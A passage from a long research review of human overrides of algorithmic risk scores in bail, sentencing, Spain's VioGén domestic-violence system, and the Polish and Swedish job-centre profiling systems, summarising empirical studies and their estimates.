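Albright compared about 131,000 decisions from before and after the law. Lenient bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants, an increase of about half from the starting rate of 31%. Judges still rejected the recommendation in roughly half of the cases where it applied.

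The recommendation may not account for all of the increase. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright separated the two effects by looking at defendants close to the cut-offs.

Before the law, defendants just below the high-risk cut-off were 6.5 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. They had a lower risk label, and fewer of them had felony convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The recommendation can account for at most the extra 6.2 points at this cut-off.

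At the boundary between low and moderate risk, the label changes but the recommendation stays the same. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the labels in about 7.9 / 9.9 = 80% of cases. If so, the label's effect at the high-risk cut-off would have been at most 6.5 / 0.8 = 8.1 points if judges had used it in every case. Their starting to use it in the other 20% of cases would then explain at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points.

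The recommendation itself accounts for the remaining 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off got lenient bail, so the recommendation raised the rate by 30% to 40% for defendants near the cut-off. The estimate of the gap before the law is fairly noisy, because Albright had less than three months of data from that period.

### Protection from blame

Albright also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges hardly need a score to see that these people are low-risk, so if recommendations only gave judges information, they should not have affected bail decisions for this group. Yet the rate of lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

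Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody finds out when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well. Judges therefore have a reason to be too strict, and a recommendation to release lets them share the blame with someone else (in Kentucky, the state legislature).

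In a simplified version of Albright's model, m is the chance that a defendant commits misconduct if released and B is the blame the judge would then face. Let d be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and K the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge prefers money bail when mB is greater than dK, or

m > dK / B.

Suppose d is 0.5, K is 2 and B is 10. The judge then requires money from anyone whose risk is above 10%. If a recommendation to release cuts the blame, B, to 5, the threshold rises to 20%. Defendants with a risk between 10% and 20% are then released without paying, although the judge's opinion of them has not changed.

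Some anecdotal evidence supports this. Albright cites reports that New York judges told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed people. Critics said, among other things, that the bail did not fit his risk assessment. Albright also cites David Hausman's study of immigration detention, which found that release rates fell by half after the government removed release recommendations from its tool. But the tool's risk predictions changed at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole drop.

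The Kentucky results are stronger evidence against the information theory than for the blame theory. Judges may have treated the recommendation as an instruction from lawmakers, or may have found accepting a default easier than giving a reason. Either would produce the same pattern, and Albright did not directly measure how much blame judges expected.

The effects of the law also faded. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), an earlier study covering a longer period, found that bail decisions changed significantly but that the share of defendants released rose only slightly. (Some defendants pay money bail and go home anyway.) The changes then eroded as judges returned to their old habits. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) reports that the effects of such tools have sometimes shrunk within months elsewhere too. Blame doesn't obviously explain the decline, since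 the recommendation offered judges the same protection years later. Perhaps judges learned that they could override it with a two-word reason and no one would object.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

Albright measures how much judges followed the recommendation, but not whether they were right when they rejected it. That is much harder to measure because nobody sees how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, just as nobody sees whether the applicants whom lenders refuse would have repaid.

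*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool scored defendants from 1 to 6 on their risk of missing court and, separately, on their risk of committing a new crime. It recommended detention for defendants with the highest new-crime score, who made up about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else.

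The score was advisory, and judges could override it for any reason. They usually decided from a written report before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

These data are almost no use for judging the quality of the overrides without an estimate of how the detained defendants would have behaved. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranges from 0%, if all of those defendants would have committed misconduct, to 98%, if all of them would have behaved well.

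Angelova and colleagues used the fact that defendants could not choose their judge. The judge on shift took the case, so judges who worked the same kinds of shift saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone and others were much stricter. The lenient judges' results therefore show roughly what would have happened if the strict judges had released the people they jailed.

If one judge had released every defendant, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants would be the rate for defendants in general. No judge did, so the researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against the share that judge released. They fitted a straight line through the 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released.

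They repeated this for defendants below each risk score, which gave the misconduct rate the algorithm would have produced at different release rates. Then they compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a rule that released the 80% with the lowest scores.

Holding the release rate fixed separates a judge's skill at ranking defendants by risk from the judge's strictness. A judge who wants to jail more people but ranks them as the algorithm does will get the same result. With the rate fixed, a judge who jails someone the algorithm would release must also release someone it would jail, so the override reduces misconduct only if the jailed person was the riskier of the two.

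### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10% did better. Overall, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that letting the algorithm decide, at the judges' existing release rates, would have prevented about 300 cases of misconduct a year.

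They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than someone choosing at random. This sounds implausible, but it follows from two of their figures. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. If the rate for all defendants would have been 14.7%, the rate for the 17% who stayed in jail must have been

(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) / 0.17 ≈ 9%.

By these estimates, the people in jail would have been safer to release than the people judges did release. But the 14.7% is an extrapolation with a standard error of one point. If the true figure were 15.7%, the people in jail would have had a rate of about 15%. The 69% has a standard error of 14 points, so it is much less certain than the finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm.

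That finding holds when the researchers count only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, and when they weight each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. It also holds within groups of defendants by race, age, education and severity of the charge. A more sophisticated algorithm that used the same facts outperformed 95% of the judges.

Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half too, so their results were not simply luck. The correlation between the two halves was 0.64 after the researchers allowed for statistical noise.

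### What the better judges did differently

The estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best 10%. Angelova and colleagues therefore divided the judges into those who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm and the rest. The second group did better on average, although it probably included some judges who were slightly worse than the algorithm.

The better judges overrode about as often as the others. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. No other characteristic made a clear difference, including experience, sex, race, party and legal background.

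Both groups also used the facts in the algorithm in almost the same way. They differed in how they used information outside it, such as the defendant's address and the notes that pretrial officers added to the report. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no phone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave too little weight to the officers' warnings, such as a note about a threat to a victim, even though these warnings did predict misconduct.

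The weaker judges also relied more on money bail, which requires guessing what the defendant can afford. The report did not cover the defendant's finances. The better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

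The weaker judges also became stricter after handling the case of a defendant accused of a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Such a case provides very little information about the next defendant, and usually a different judge had released the accused person.

Banning all overrides would have improved decisions overall in this city, but it would also have stopped the judges whose overrides were improvements. Angelova and colleagues suggest training the other judges to focus on the private information that matters. Restricting only the weaker judges would be more direct, but it would require better estimates of each judge's performance than these data provide.

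### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Court officials called commissioners decided between a signature bond, which requires only a promise to return to court, and cash bail. They received the assessment's scores and recommendation only if the case number ended in an even digit.

PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases who had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail and the defence asked for a signature bond. The official hearing the case called it "a close call" and decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond.

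Such cases seem to have been fairly uncommon. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the first part of the trial. Commissioners' decisions matched the recommendation 75.5% of the time when they saw it, and 69.9% when they didn't. The table gives the rates of disagreement, calculated from the paper's case counts.

| Recommendation | Disagreement without seeing it | Disagreement after seeing it |
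|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| All cases | 30% | 24% |

Commissioners agreed with the tool's recommendation 75% of the time, but they would have made most of those decisions anyway, and the recommendation changed only about one in 18.

Overrides went in a similar direction in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where judges rejected about half of the harsh recommendations and about an eighth of the lenient ones. Officials in both places routinely released people against harsh recommendations. They should have been reluctant to do so if blame were all that mattered, so protection from blame can't be the whole explanation of how they use scores.

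The trial also helps researchers work around the problem of unseen outcomes. People were assigned to groups at random, so about the same number in each group would have committed a new crime if released on a signature bond. If the scores had helped commissioners identify those people, the commissioners should have made fewer mistakes overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the number of mistakes.

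They also estimated what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. It decided no case alone in the trial, so they could calculate only a range of possible results. Even so, the tool would clearly have imposed more needless cash bail than the commissioners did. If needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime after a signature bond, the commissioners were the better choice. At lower values, they could not tell which was better.

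The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why this finding looks like the opposite of Angelova and colleagues' result. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's recommendations as they stood. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while commissioners working without it imposed cash bail in 25%. A cut-off that strict will produce more needless bail even if the score ranks people well. A more lenient cut-off might have narrowed the gap.

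The Wisconsin score probably did not rank people very well, though. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the full trial, people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores. Scores predicted misconduct much better in the city Angelova and colleagues studied, where officials had built the tool from local data.

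The full trial confirmed that the recommendations had some influence. Among defendants with a new-crime score of 5, commissioners gave 45% a signature bond when they saw the scores and 58% when they didn't. A rise in cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. But new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly. In the group with scores, 28% of defendants committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group.

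Danser and colleagues suggest another reason for this besides the weak score. They estimate that the choice of bail affected the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. The rest would have stayed out of trouble or got into it regardless. If that is right, even a perfect score could have done little for public safety in Dane County, though it could still have spared people from paying bail for no benefit.

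### Overrides before the judge sees the case

A pretrial officer may change a risk tool's recommendation before a judge accepts or rejects it. Riley interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services, 48 of them in Virginia, and observed the process in eight places. Virginia's officers interview defendants in jail, enter the answers into the state's risk tool and send a report to the court. If they disagree with the tool's recommendation, they can record a different one and explain why in a short paragraph.

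Under state guidelines, officers should not override more than 15% of recommendations. One officer who very frequently overrode them said that the state had occasionally questioned him and reviewed his compliance, but had never punished him. Other officers never used overrides, because they believed the tool worked best without them.

Officers can easily get round the limit. An officer can leave the recommendation alone but describe "aggravating" or "mitigating" circumstances in the report, which does not count as an override. An officer can also change the score. One told Riley that when a defendant was close to the cut-off, they would go back and "play with" the entries for employment and drug use to see whether the recommendation changed.

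Two officers can give the same defendant different scores without either meaning to override anything, because the entries leave a lot of room for interpretation. Employment counts if the defendant works enough hours a week, but two officers in the same agency gave Riley different minimums, 20 hours and 30. The state manual lists past drug treatment as a sign of drug abuse but doesn't specify how far back to look.

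Some officers overrode the tool because they had a different idea of safety. The tool predicts missed court dates and new arrests, but one officer worried that a homeless person who used heroin every day would die if released. Others thought the tool used too little information. If someone with no criminal record was charged with arson, one officer would keep the release recommendation but ask for a detailed plan of support and supervision.

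Officers also commonly overrode the score because they feared blame. One officer always recommended detention for people accused of rape, whatever the tool recommended, in case the person raped somebody else after release. The officer preferred to override a computer and "let the judge override me". At another agency, prosecutors had blamed officers for the tool's recommendations so often that every report now carries a disclaimer that the computer produced the recommendations.

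A score therefore protects officials from blame only if others hold the score or its designers responsible. Kentucky's judges could point to a state law, but Virginia's officers had to put their own agency's name on the recommendation, and they felt safer overriding it for the most frightening charges.

Riley's interviews can't show how common these practices are or whether the officers were right, but Angelova and colleagues provide a little evidence on both. With a supervisor's approval, officers in the city they studied recommended overrides in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention. The officers' written warnings did predict misconduct, so at least some of their objections contained useful information, but this doesn't establish that detention was the right response.

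Kentucky now calculates scores in state-run call centres and uses the Public Safety Assessment, which requires no interview. This removes some of the variation, but officers still write reports that can persuade a judge to depart from the recommendation. Riley heard of a manager in another place with no formal override policy who built a good relationship with the judges, partly by bringing cake to their meetings, and had her staff add their own accounts of each case to the file. If judges then follow the staff's account instead of the tool, official figures will show the override as the judge's.

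### Sentencing in Virginia and Pennsylvania

Overrides are harder to judge at sentencing because the decision, like those at the hotline, involves more than prediction. Angelova and colleagues point out that bail judges in the city they studied may consider only the risk of misconduct, while a sentencing judge may also consider other aims, such as what the offender deserves.

Virginia has a separate score for sentencing people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes, such as theft and drug offences. It identifies low-risk people who could receive an alternative to prison or jail, and judges are free to ignore it. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024) that the score led judges to give shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer ones to people with high scores. But many judges followed it selectively, and there was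 no detectable reduction in reoffending or imprisonment.

Young defendants benefited most when judges departed from the tool's scores. The tool gives young people higher scores because they reoffend more often, but judges often sentenced them more leniently than those scores implied. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people seem less responsible for what they do, though this leniency would be a mistake if prediction were the only goal.

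Judges were less willing to show leniency to Black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores. Riley, who cites an earlier version of the study, says the overrides disadvantaged Black and older defendants. The freedom to override the tool let judges apply a principle that it left out, but it also let them treat people with the same score unequally.

Wrong recommendations can also influence judges. Albright cites a 2012 study by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl of sentencing guidelines, an older and simpler kind of recommendation. Officials sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in calculating the recommended sentence. Comparable defendants received longer sentences when the recommendation was too high and shorter ones when it was too low, although the guidelines were only advisory.

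In Pennsylvania, by contrast, judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's new sentencing tool. Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other officials there for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), and some of them called the tool useless or a waste of time. Pruss argues that algorithm aversion was not the main reason judges ignored it.

She blames the way the courts and the state's sentencing commission organised the tool's use. It did not fit well with counties' own customs about when to order a pre-sentence report, which details the offender's background. Judges were also poorly informed about it. And after years of public opposition, the commission had weakened the tool until it mainly flagged cases in which a judge might want more information. It no longer recommended a decision, so following it did little to help judges decide or to protect them if a decision turned out badly.

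## Police and job centres in Spain, Poland and Sweden

Spanish police officers can change the risk level that a computer assigns to a victim of partner violence, but by the usual estimate they leave it unchanged about 95% of the time. In Poland, job-centre staff changed a computer's classification of unemployed people in 0.58% of cases. Caseworkers at Sweden's employment service departed from an algorithm's recommendation in 13.5% of cases. Of the three countries, only Sweden has good evidence on whether the overrides helped.

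### VioGén's risk levels

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007 to keep track of women who report violence by a current or former partner. An officer asks the woman a series of questions and enters her answers into the software, which estimates the risk that the man will attack her again. The five risk levels are "not appreciated" (in effect, negligible), low, medium, high and extreme.

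San Martín Segura (2023) describes the formula as actuarial, like the parole and bail scores in earlier sections. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* quotes Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist who has run VioGén since its early stages, calling it a "simple algorithm". The formula gives more weight to the answers that research has linked most closely to repeat violence. López Ossorio declined to disclose the exact formula.

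Each level comes with a set of police measures, according to Ministerio de Igualdad's *Atención policial*, and the level can change as the case develops. Officers discreetly check on the woman from time to time at the lowest levels and give her an alarm button, among other protections, at the highest. Judges may also consider the level when a woman asks for a restraining order. An officer who accepts the level therefore largely decides how much protection she gets.

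The score is officially advisory. *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios, 2020), the ministry's guide for police, describes a risk assessment as an estimate to help the professional decide, and "not a prediction of the future". Officers are also taught to overrule the software when the evidence warrants it, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (The New York Times, 2024).

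Officers seem able to overrule the algorithm mainly by raising its score. AlgorithmWatch reports that they can do this by hand if they see a higher risk, and mentions no power to lower the score. But officers have recorded a lower level at least once, whether or not the rules allowed it. *Actuaciones del Cuerpo Nacional de Policía en violencia de género* (2023) discusses a case in which the algorithm rated the risk "low" and officers entered "not appreciated". In September 2020 a court ruled against the Interior Ministry in that case.

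A rule that allows only increases makes some sense because, as at the child-abuse hotline, missing someone in danger is much worse than protecting someone who turns out not to need it.

### The 95% figure

AlgorithmWatch traces the figure to a 2014 study, which found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Spanish officials gave The New York Times about the same figure a decade later. They may have had newer data or been repeating the old estimate, so the figure is more reliable for 2014 than for later years.

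If it is right, the override rate is about 5%, but officers didn't necessarily agree with the other 95% of scores. If they could only raise levels, an officer who thought a score too high would have left it unchanged, and so would one who thought it too low but was in a hurry.

There is some reason to think officers should have raised more scores. According to Interior Ministry figures, about 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated at low risk reported further harm. Suppose failing to prevent an attack is ten times as bad as giving a woman protection she doesn't need, and the extra protection would work. Protecting her more closely is then worthwhile whenever her risk is above 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9%. The average woman at the low level is above that threshold, so an officer wouldn't need a very strong reason to raise her level. But the police don't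 have enough officers to watch everyone closely, and no protection works every time.

### Deaths after low scores

In January 2022 Lobna Hemid's husband beat her at their home near Madrid. VioGén rated her risk as low, and the police accepted the rating. About seven weeks later he stabbed her to death.

At least 247 women have been killed by a current or former partner since 2007 after a VioGén assessment, The New York Times reports. In a judicial review of 98 of these killings, 55 of the women had a negligible or low risk score.

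Whether 56% of deaths in the bottom two levels is a poor result depends on how many of the women assessed were placed there. If 85% were (a hypothetical figure), the top three levels would contain 15% of the women and 44% of the deaths, so a woman in those levels would be more than four times as likely to die as a woman in the bottom two. A score can rank people fairly well and still miss most of the victims of a rare crime. Police also protect women with high scores more closely, which probably prevents some deaths and makes those scores look less accurate than they were.

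For the same reason, researchers can't tell from the deaths how often officers should have overridden the score. They would need to know what officers knew about each woman at the time, including the many with low scores who were not attacked again.

### The outside audit and the 2025 overhaul

Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, offered the Interior Ministry a free and confidential internal audit of VioGén. Officials welcomed the idea but never acted on it, according to Eticas's full report (Eticas, 2024). In 2021 Eticas began an external audit instead, with the Ana Bella Foundation, which works with women who have survived domestic violence.

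Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk* summarises an audit of VioGén, in which the auditors reverse-engineered the system and interviewed women it had assessed. Of these women, 80% reported problems with VioGén and only 35% knew their risk score. They may not have been typical, since Eticas worked with a survivors' group. The auditors were most concerned that officers kept 95% of the scores, although the ministry had designed the system to make recommendations. They thought this left the decision about protection to an algorithm.

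The government announced a major overhaul in January 2025 after questions about how well VioGén worked, according to The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) sets out a new protocol for assessing and managing risk. It replaces the 2019 rules, which were the latest of several revisions since 2007. The 95% figure and the death counts therefore describe earlier versions of the system.

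### Three profiles for Poland's unemployed

Poland introduced its system in 2014 in nearly 350 local job centres, which had far too little money to help everyone who registered. The government wanted staff to distribute training, subsidies and other help by a common standard instead of their own judgement.

A questionnaire of 24 questions sorted each unemployed person into one of three groups, called profiles. The software filled in eight answers, such as age, sex, education and time out of work, from existing records. A counsellor answered the other 16 questions after interviewing the person. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people who seemed harder to employ. The software combined the points into measures of "distance from the labour market" and readiness for work, and compared the results with fixed cut-offs.

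| Profile | Supposed chance of finding work | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | 2% | Job placement and a few others, such as money to start a business |
| II | Medium | 65% | The widest range |
| III | Low | 33% | Special programmes or outsourced services, which few job centres offered |

The shares come from HIIG, a German research institute. In practice, a third of unemployed people could get almost no help.

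Officials had decided in advance roughly how many people they wanted in each profile, at first 20%, 60% and 20%, and adjusted the formula to match, so the points were not really a prediction. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that the formula reflected such prior assumptions instead of the results of analysis, and that the data on unemployed people were unreliable. So there was no good reason to expect the classification to be more accurate than a counsellor's opinion.

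### Why Polish staff rarely changed a profile

Counsellors had the final choice of profile. They could accept the computer's choice without explanation, but had to type a justification to change it. A message highlighted in green reminded them that the system recorded all such changes.

In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska take the 0.58% figure from a 2015 labour ministry report, which also found that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once. There were 234 unemployed people per counsellor in 2014. If each counsellor profiled that many, 0.58% would average about 1.4 changes per counsellor, or about three for each counsellor who made any. Later figures were higher, but below 4%.

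Writing a justification took time, and counsellors knew the ministry could check it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives similar reasons: most staff had no time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

The average interview with a counsellor lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and 69% of interviews in 2015 took four minutes or less. Four minutes allows 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions, so a counsellor would rarely learn much that the questionnaire left out.

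The training material also allowed counsellors to change the profile if a person's attitude didn't seem to match their answers. This is a doubtful reason for an override, because it is closer to a feeling that somebody sounds evasive than to a clear fact the profile leaves out, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example.

But the low override rate greatly understates how much staff influenced the results. The questionnaire offered 22 reasons why someone might have difficulty taking a job, but homelessness and a criminal record weren't among them. One counsellor entered "too much competition" for a homeless person if the main problem was the lack of an address, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the points were. Counsellors also skipped questions when they thought they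 knew the answer.

By choosing the answers, counsellors could control the profile without writing a justification or recording a change, much as Virginia's pretrial officers could adjust a defendant's entries. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) conclude in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* that such workarounds, along with national policy and how each office was run, help explain why staff who disliked the algorithm seldom overrode it openly. AlgorithmWatch likewise reports that many offices treated the computer's result as final, while others used it as only one part of a broader assessment.

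These hidden changes were not necessarily improvements. The ministry advised counsellors not to show people the questionnaire or the possible answers, so a jobseeker could not correct a wrong entry. Some people didn't know they had a profile, and nobody could appeal against one.

### The constitutional ruling

The ministry also kept the scoring rules secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, won access to them in court. Poland's Supreme Audit Office then found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in profile III. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed.

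A narrower legal objection led to the end of the system in 2019. The Human Rights Commissioner argued that parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data the tool could use, rather than leaving the government to do so in a regulation. The Constitutional Tribunal agreed in 2018. In theory, the government could then have moved the list of data into a statute and kept the algorithm, but it chose to abolish profiling.

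The tribunal did not have to decide whether a counsellor with five minutes and a green warning was a real check on the computer. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that research on human oversight has concentrated on automation bias, people's tendency to rely on machines, and neglected their working conditions. The Polish case supports this because, although automation bias may have played some part, even counsellors who saw that a profile was wrong had good reasons not to change it.

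### How Sweden assigns jobseekers

Sweden's Public Employment Service began using its algorithm in 2020, when the government wanted the agency to focus on people at risk of long-term unemployment. In *Prediction versus Discretion*, Rambjer (2025) studied how caseworkers used the algorithm in 2022.

A jobseeker registers online and books a remote meeting with a caseworker. The algorithm uses 26 facts, including age, education, desired occupation, earlier unemployment and conditions in the person's postcode area. It estimates the chance of finding full-time work within six months and the chance of finding part-time work, and adds the two. A higher score means the person is more likely to find a job without help.

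The caseworker sees only the resulting recommendation. "Independent search" means the person looks for work mostly alone, using online tools. "Job search assistance" means coaching from a private company, and "intensive support" covers training, language courses and similar help.

For most of 2022, the cut-off for searching alone was 0.2 during the first 250 days of unemployment. After that it rose with time, so a person could get a recommendation for a programme simply by staying unemployed. In September the service shortened the initial period from 250 days to 180.

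The algorithm wasn't very accurate. It classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. The service had also trained it on incomplete records. In a manual check, 20% to 25% of case files mentioned that the person had found work or started full-time studies, but the database had not recorded this.

The conditions for an override depended on its direction.

| Override | Condition in 2022 |
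|---|---|
| Into job search assistance | Approval from a committee |
| Out of job search assistance | A recorded reason, and strong advice against it |
| Between independent search and intensive support | None |

The algorithm's recommendation was therefore the default for some choices and advisory for others. The committee made it harder to add coaching, just as the need for supervisors' approval made it harder to close a case in Allegheny.

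Rambjer counts an override when the caseworker and the algorithm disagree about whether a person should look for work alone or enter a programme. The average override rate was 13.5%, but caseworkers overrode about 9% of recommendations to look for work alone and 54% of recommendations for a programme. The average is low because the algorithm recommended looking for work alone for roughly nine people in ten.

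The 54% may be too high. The database didn't record the caseworker's decision directly, so Rambjer inferred it, partly from whether the person started a programme within three months. If a caseworker chose intensive support but the jobseeker found work before it began, the data would wrongly show an override.

### Predicting need and predicting benefit

A jobseeker's need for help is different from the benefit a programme would bring. Let y₀ be the chance that a person finds a job without a programme and y₁ the chance with one. Need is the risk of staying unemployed without a programme, 1 − y₀, and benefit is the improvement a programme brings, y₁ − y₀. The Swedish algorithm estimates only y₀.

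Suppose a job centre has one place on a course and three candidates.

| Candidate | Chance of a job alone | Chance with the course | Need | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 12% | 90% | 2 points |
| Björn | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15 points |
| Carin | 80% | 82% | 20% | 2 points |

Anna needs help most, but the course does little for her, perhaps because poor health keeps her from working. Björn may need only the certificate that the course provides. Giving him the place raises the expected number of jobs by 0.15, compared with 0.02 for Anna. If the aim is to get more people into work, an algorithm could predict every chance in the second column perfectly and still put the wrong person on the course.

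That isn't the only possible aim. Sweden's government tells the service to give priority to people at high risk of long-term unemployment. Rambjer represents the two aims with a weight α between 0 and 1, so the value of giving someone a place is

α(1 − y₀) + (1 − α)(y₁ − y₀).

For Anna this is 0.9α + 0.02(1 − α), and for Björn it is 0.6α + 0.15(1 − α). The two are equal when α is about 0.3. If the service gives need less than 30% of the weight, Björn should get the place, and otherwise Anna should.

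Ranking people by need also produces the most jobs only if people with a better chance of finding work without help always benefit less from a programme. Earlier studies generally find larger benefits for people at higher risk, but they compare broad groups, such as those above and below the median. Many individuals could still be exceptions, like Anna.

Bail is simpler in this respect. Detention prevents misconduct by anyone the judge detains, so a good prediction of risk identifies the people whose detention would prevent the most misconduct. Police protection may be similar, if it works about as well for women at high risk as for others.

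Polish officials used a similar idea of distance from work but reached the opposite result. They gave the most help to the middle group and almost none to profile III, the group with the greatest need. This would make sense if programmes did little for people in profile III, but the points were no better than the Swedish score at measuring how much a person would benefit.

Caseworkers could in principle improve on even a perfect predictor of unemployment by noticing who would benefit from a course. Estimating that benefit by computer is harder than predicting unemployment, because it requires a randomised experiment or very detailed data on similar people who did and didn't take the course.

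### Whether the Swedish overrides helped

Jobseekers book a time without knowing which caseworker they will meet, so different caseworkers see similar people. Rambjer used this near-random assignment to study 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers.

Rambjer first tested how well caseworkers judged who needed a programme. If a caseworker is good at recognising who can manage alone, many of the people she leaves to search alone should find full-time work within six months. Rambjer compared each caseworker with the algorithm when both left the same share of people to search alone. Nobody knows how people in programmes would have done without a programme, so Rambjer estimated this from the caseworkers who sent very few people to programmes, as Angelova and colleagues did with lenient judges.

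| Who chose the people to search alone | Share finding work, compared with a random choice |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | +0.5 points |
| Algorithm, with the service's cut-offs | +1.8 points |
| Algorithm's original ranking | +2.8 points |

Only 20% of caseworkers did better than the algorithm as the service used it. Caseworkers' overrides worsened results by 1.3 points on average. The service's own cut-offs worsened them by almost as much, because they moved places towards people already unemployed for a long time and away from newer jobseekers at high risk. These estimates depend on the extrapolation. Without it, the range of possible results is too wide to be of much use.

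A caseworker who deliberately gave places to people like Björn would do badly on this test, so Rambjer also looked at total employment, including people in programmes. Jobseekers who happened to meet a caseworker with a high override rate did slightly worse. Compared with no overrides, the average override rate lowered full-time employment within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. The estimate at 12 months was smaller and not statistically clear, but earnings were about 3% lower at both points.

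People on a course often look for work less during it, which could make overrides that send more people on courses look harmful at first. But Rambjer finds that most of the six-month effect came from which people the caseworkers chose, not how many they sent to programmes. The benefits of some courses may also take more than a year to appear, and the study could not measure effects that late.

So the overrides did not trade need for benefit successfully. On average they served both aims a little worse than the algorithm would have.

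### Good and bad reasons for an override

Caseworkers had to record why they took someone out of job search assistance, so Rambjer could check how people did after each kind of override. For comparison, an estimated 55.6% of all jobseekers would find full-time work within six months on their own.

| Reason for letting the person search alone | People | Share who found full-time work |
|---|---|---|
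| Already working or about to start a job | 1,164 | 79% |
| Caseworker judged the chance of a job to be high | 502 | 62% |
| Getting help from an employer-and-union body | 295 | 39% |
| On the board of a company | 448 | 38% |
| Jobseeker refused the programme | 195 | 24% |

A job that starts next month is close to a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the algorithm doesn't have. Caseworkers' own judgements that someone would find work also did better than average, so the caseworkers had some skill at prediction. The comparison is rough because people with this recommendation had usually been unemployed for longer than average.

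The last three reasons lower the results, but two of them weren't really the caseworkers' mistakes. The service's guidelines made people ineligible for a programme if they sat on a company board or already had help from one of these bodies. A caseworker who applied the guidelines would seem worse at prediction than the algorithm, which did not take them into account. Refusals are different because a caseworker may assign people to a programme against their will, and those who refuse may lose benefits. When caseworkers accepted refusals, they respected jobseekers' wishes but left without help many people who then did not find full-time work.

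Rambjer suspects that caseworkers were also trying and failing to pick people who would benefit from a programme. That may be true, but the study has no direct evidence of what the caseworkers intended.

Overrides narrowed the gap in programme assignments between immigrants and people born in Sweden. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of the Swedish-born. By Rambjer's measure, this difference was larger than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers assigned 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of the Swedish-born to programmes. But higher override rates were associated with lower employment among the Swedish-born and no clear change among immigrants, so the extra places apparently didn't help the people who received them.

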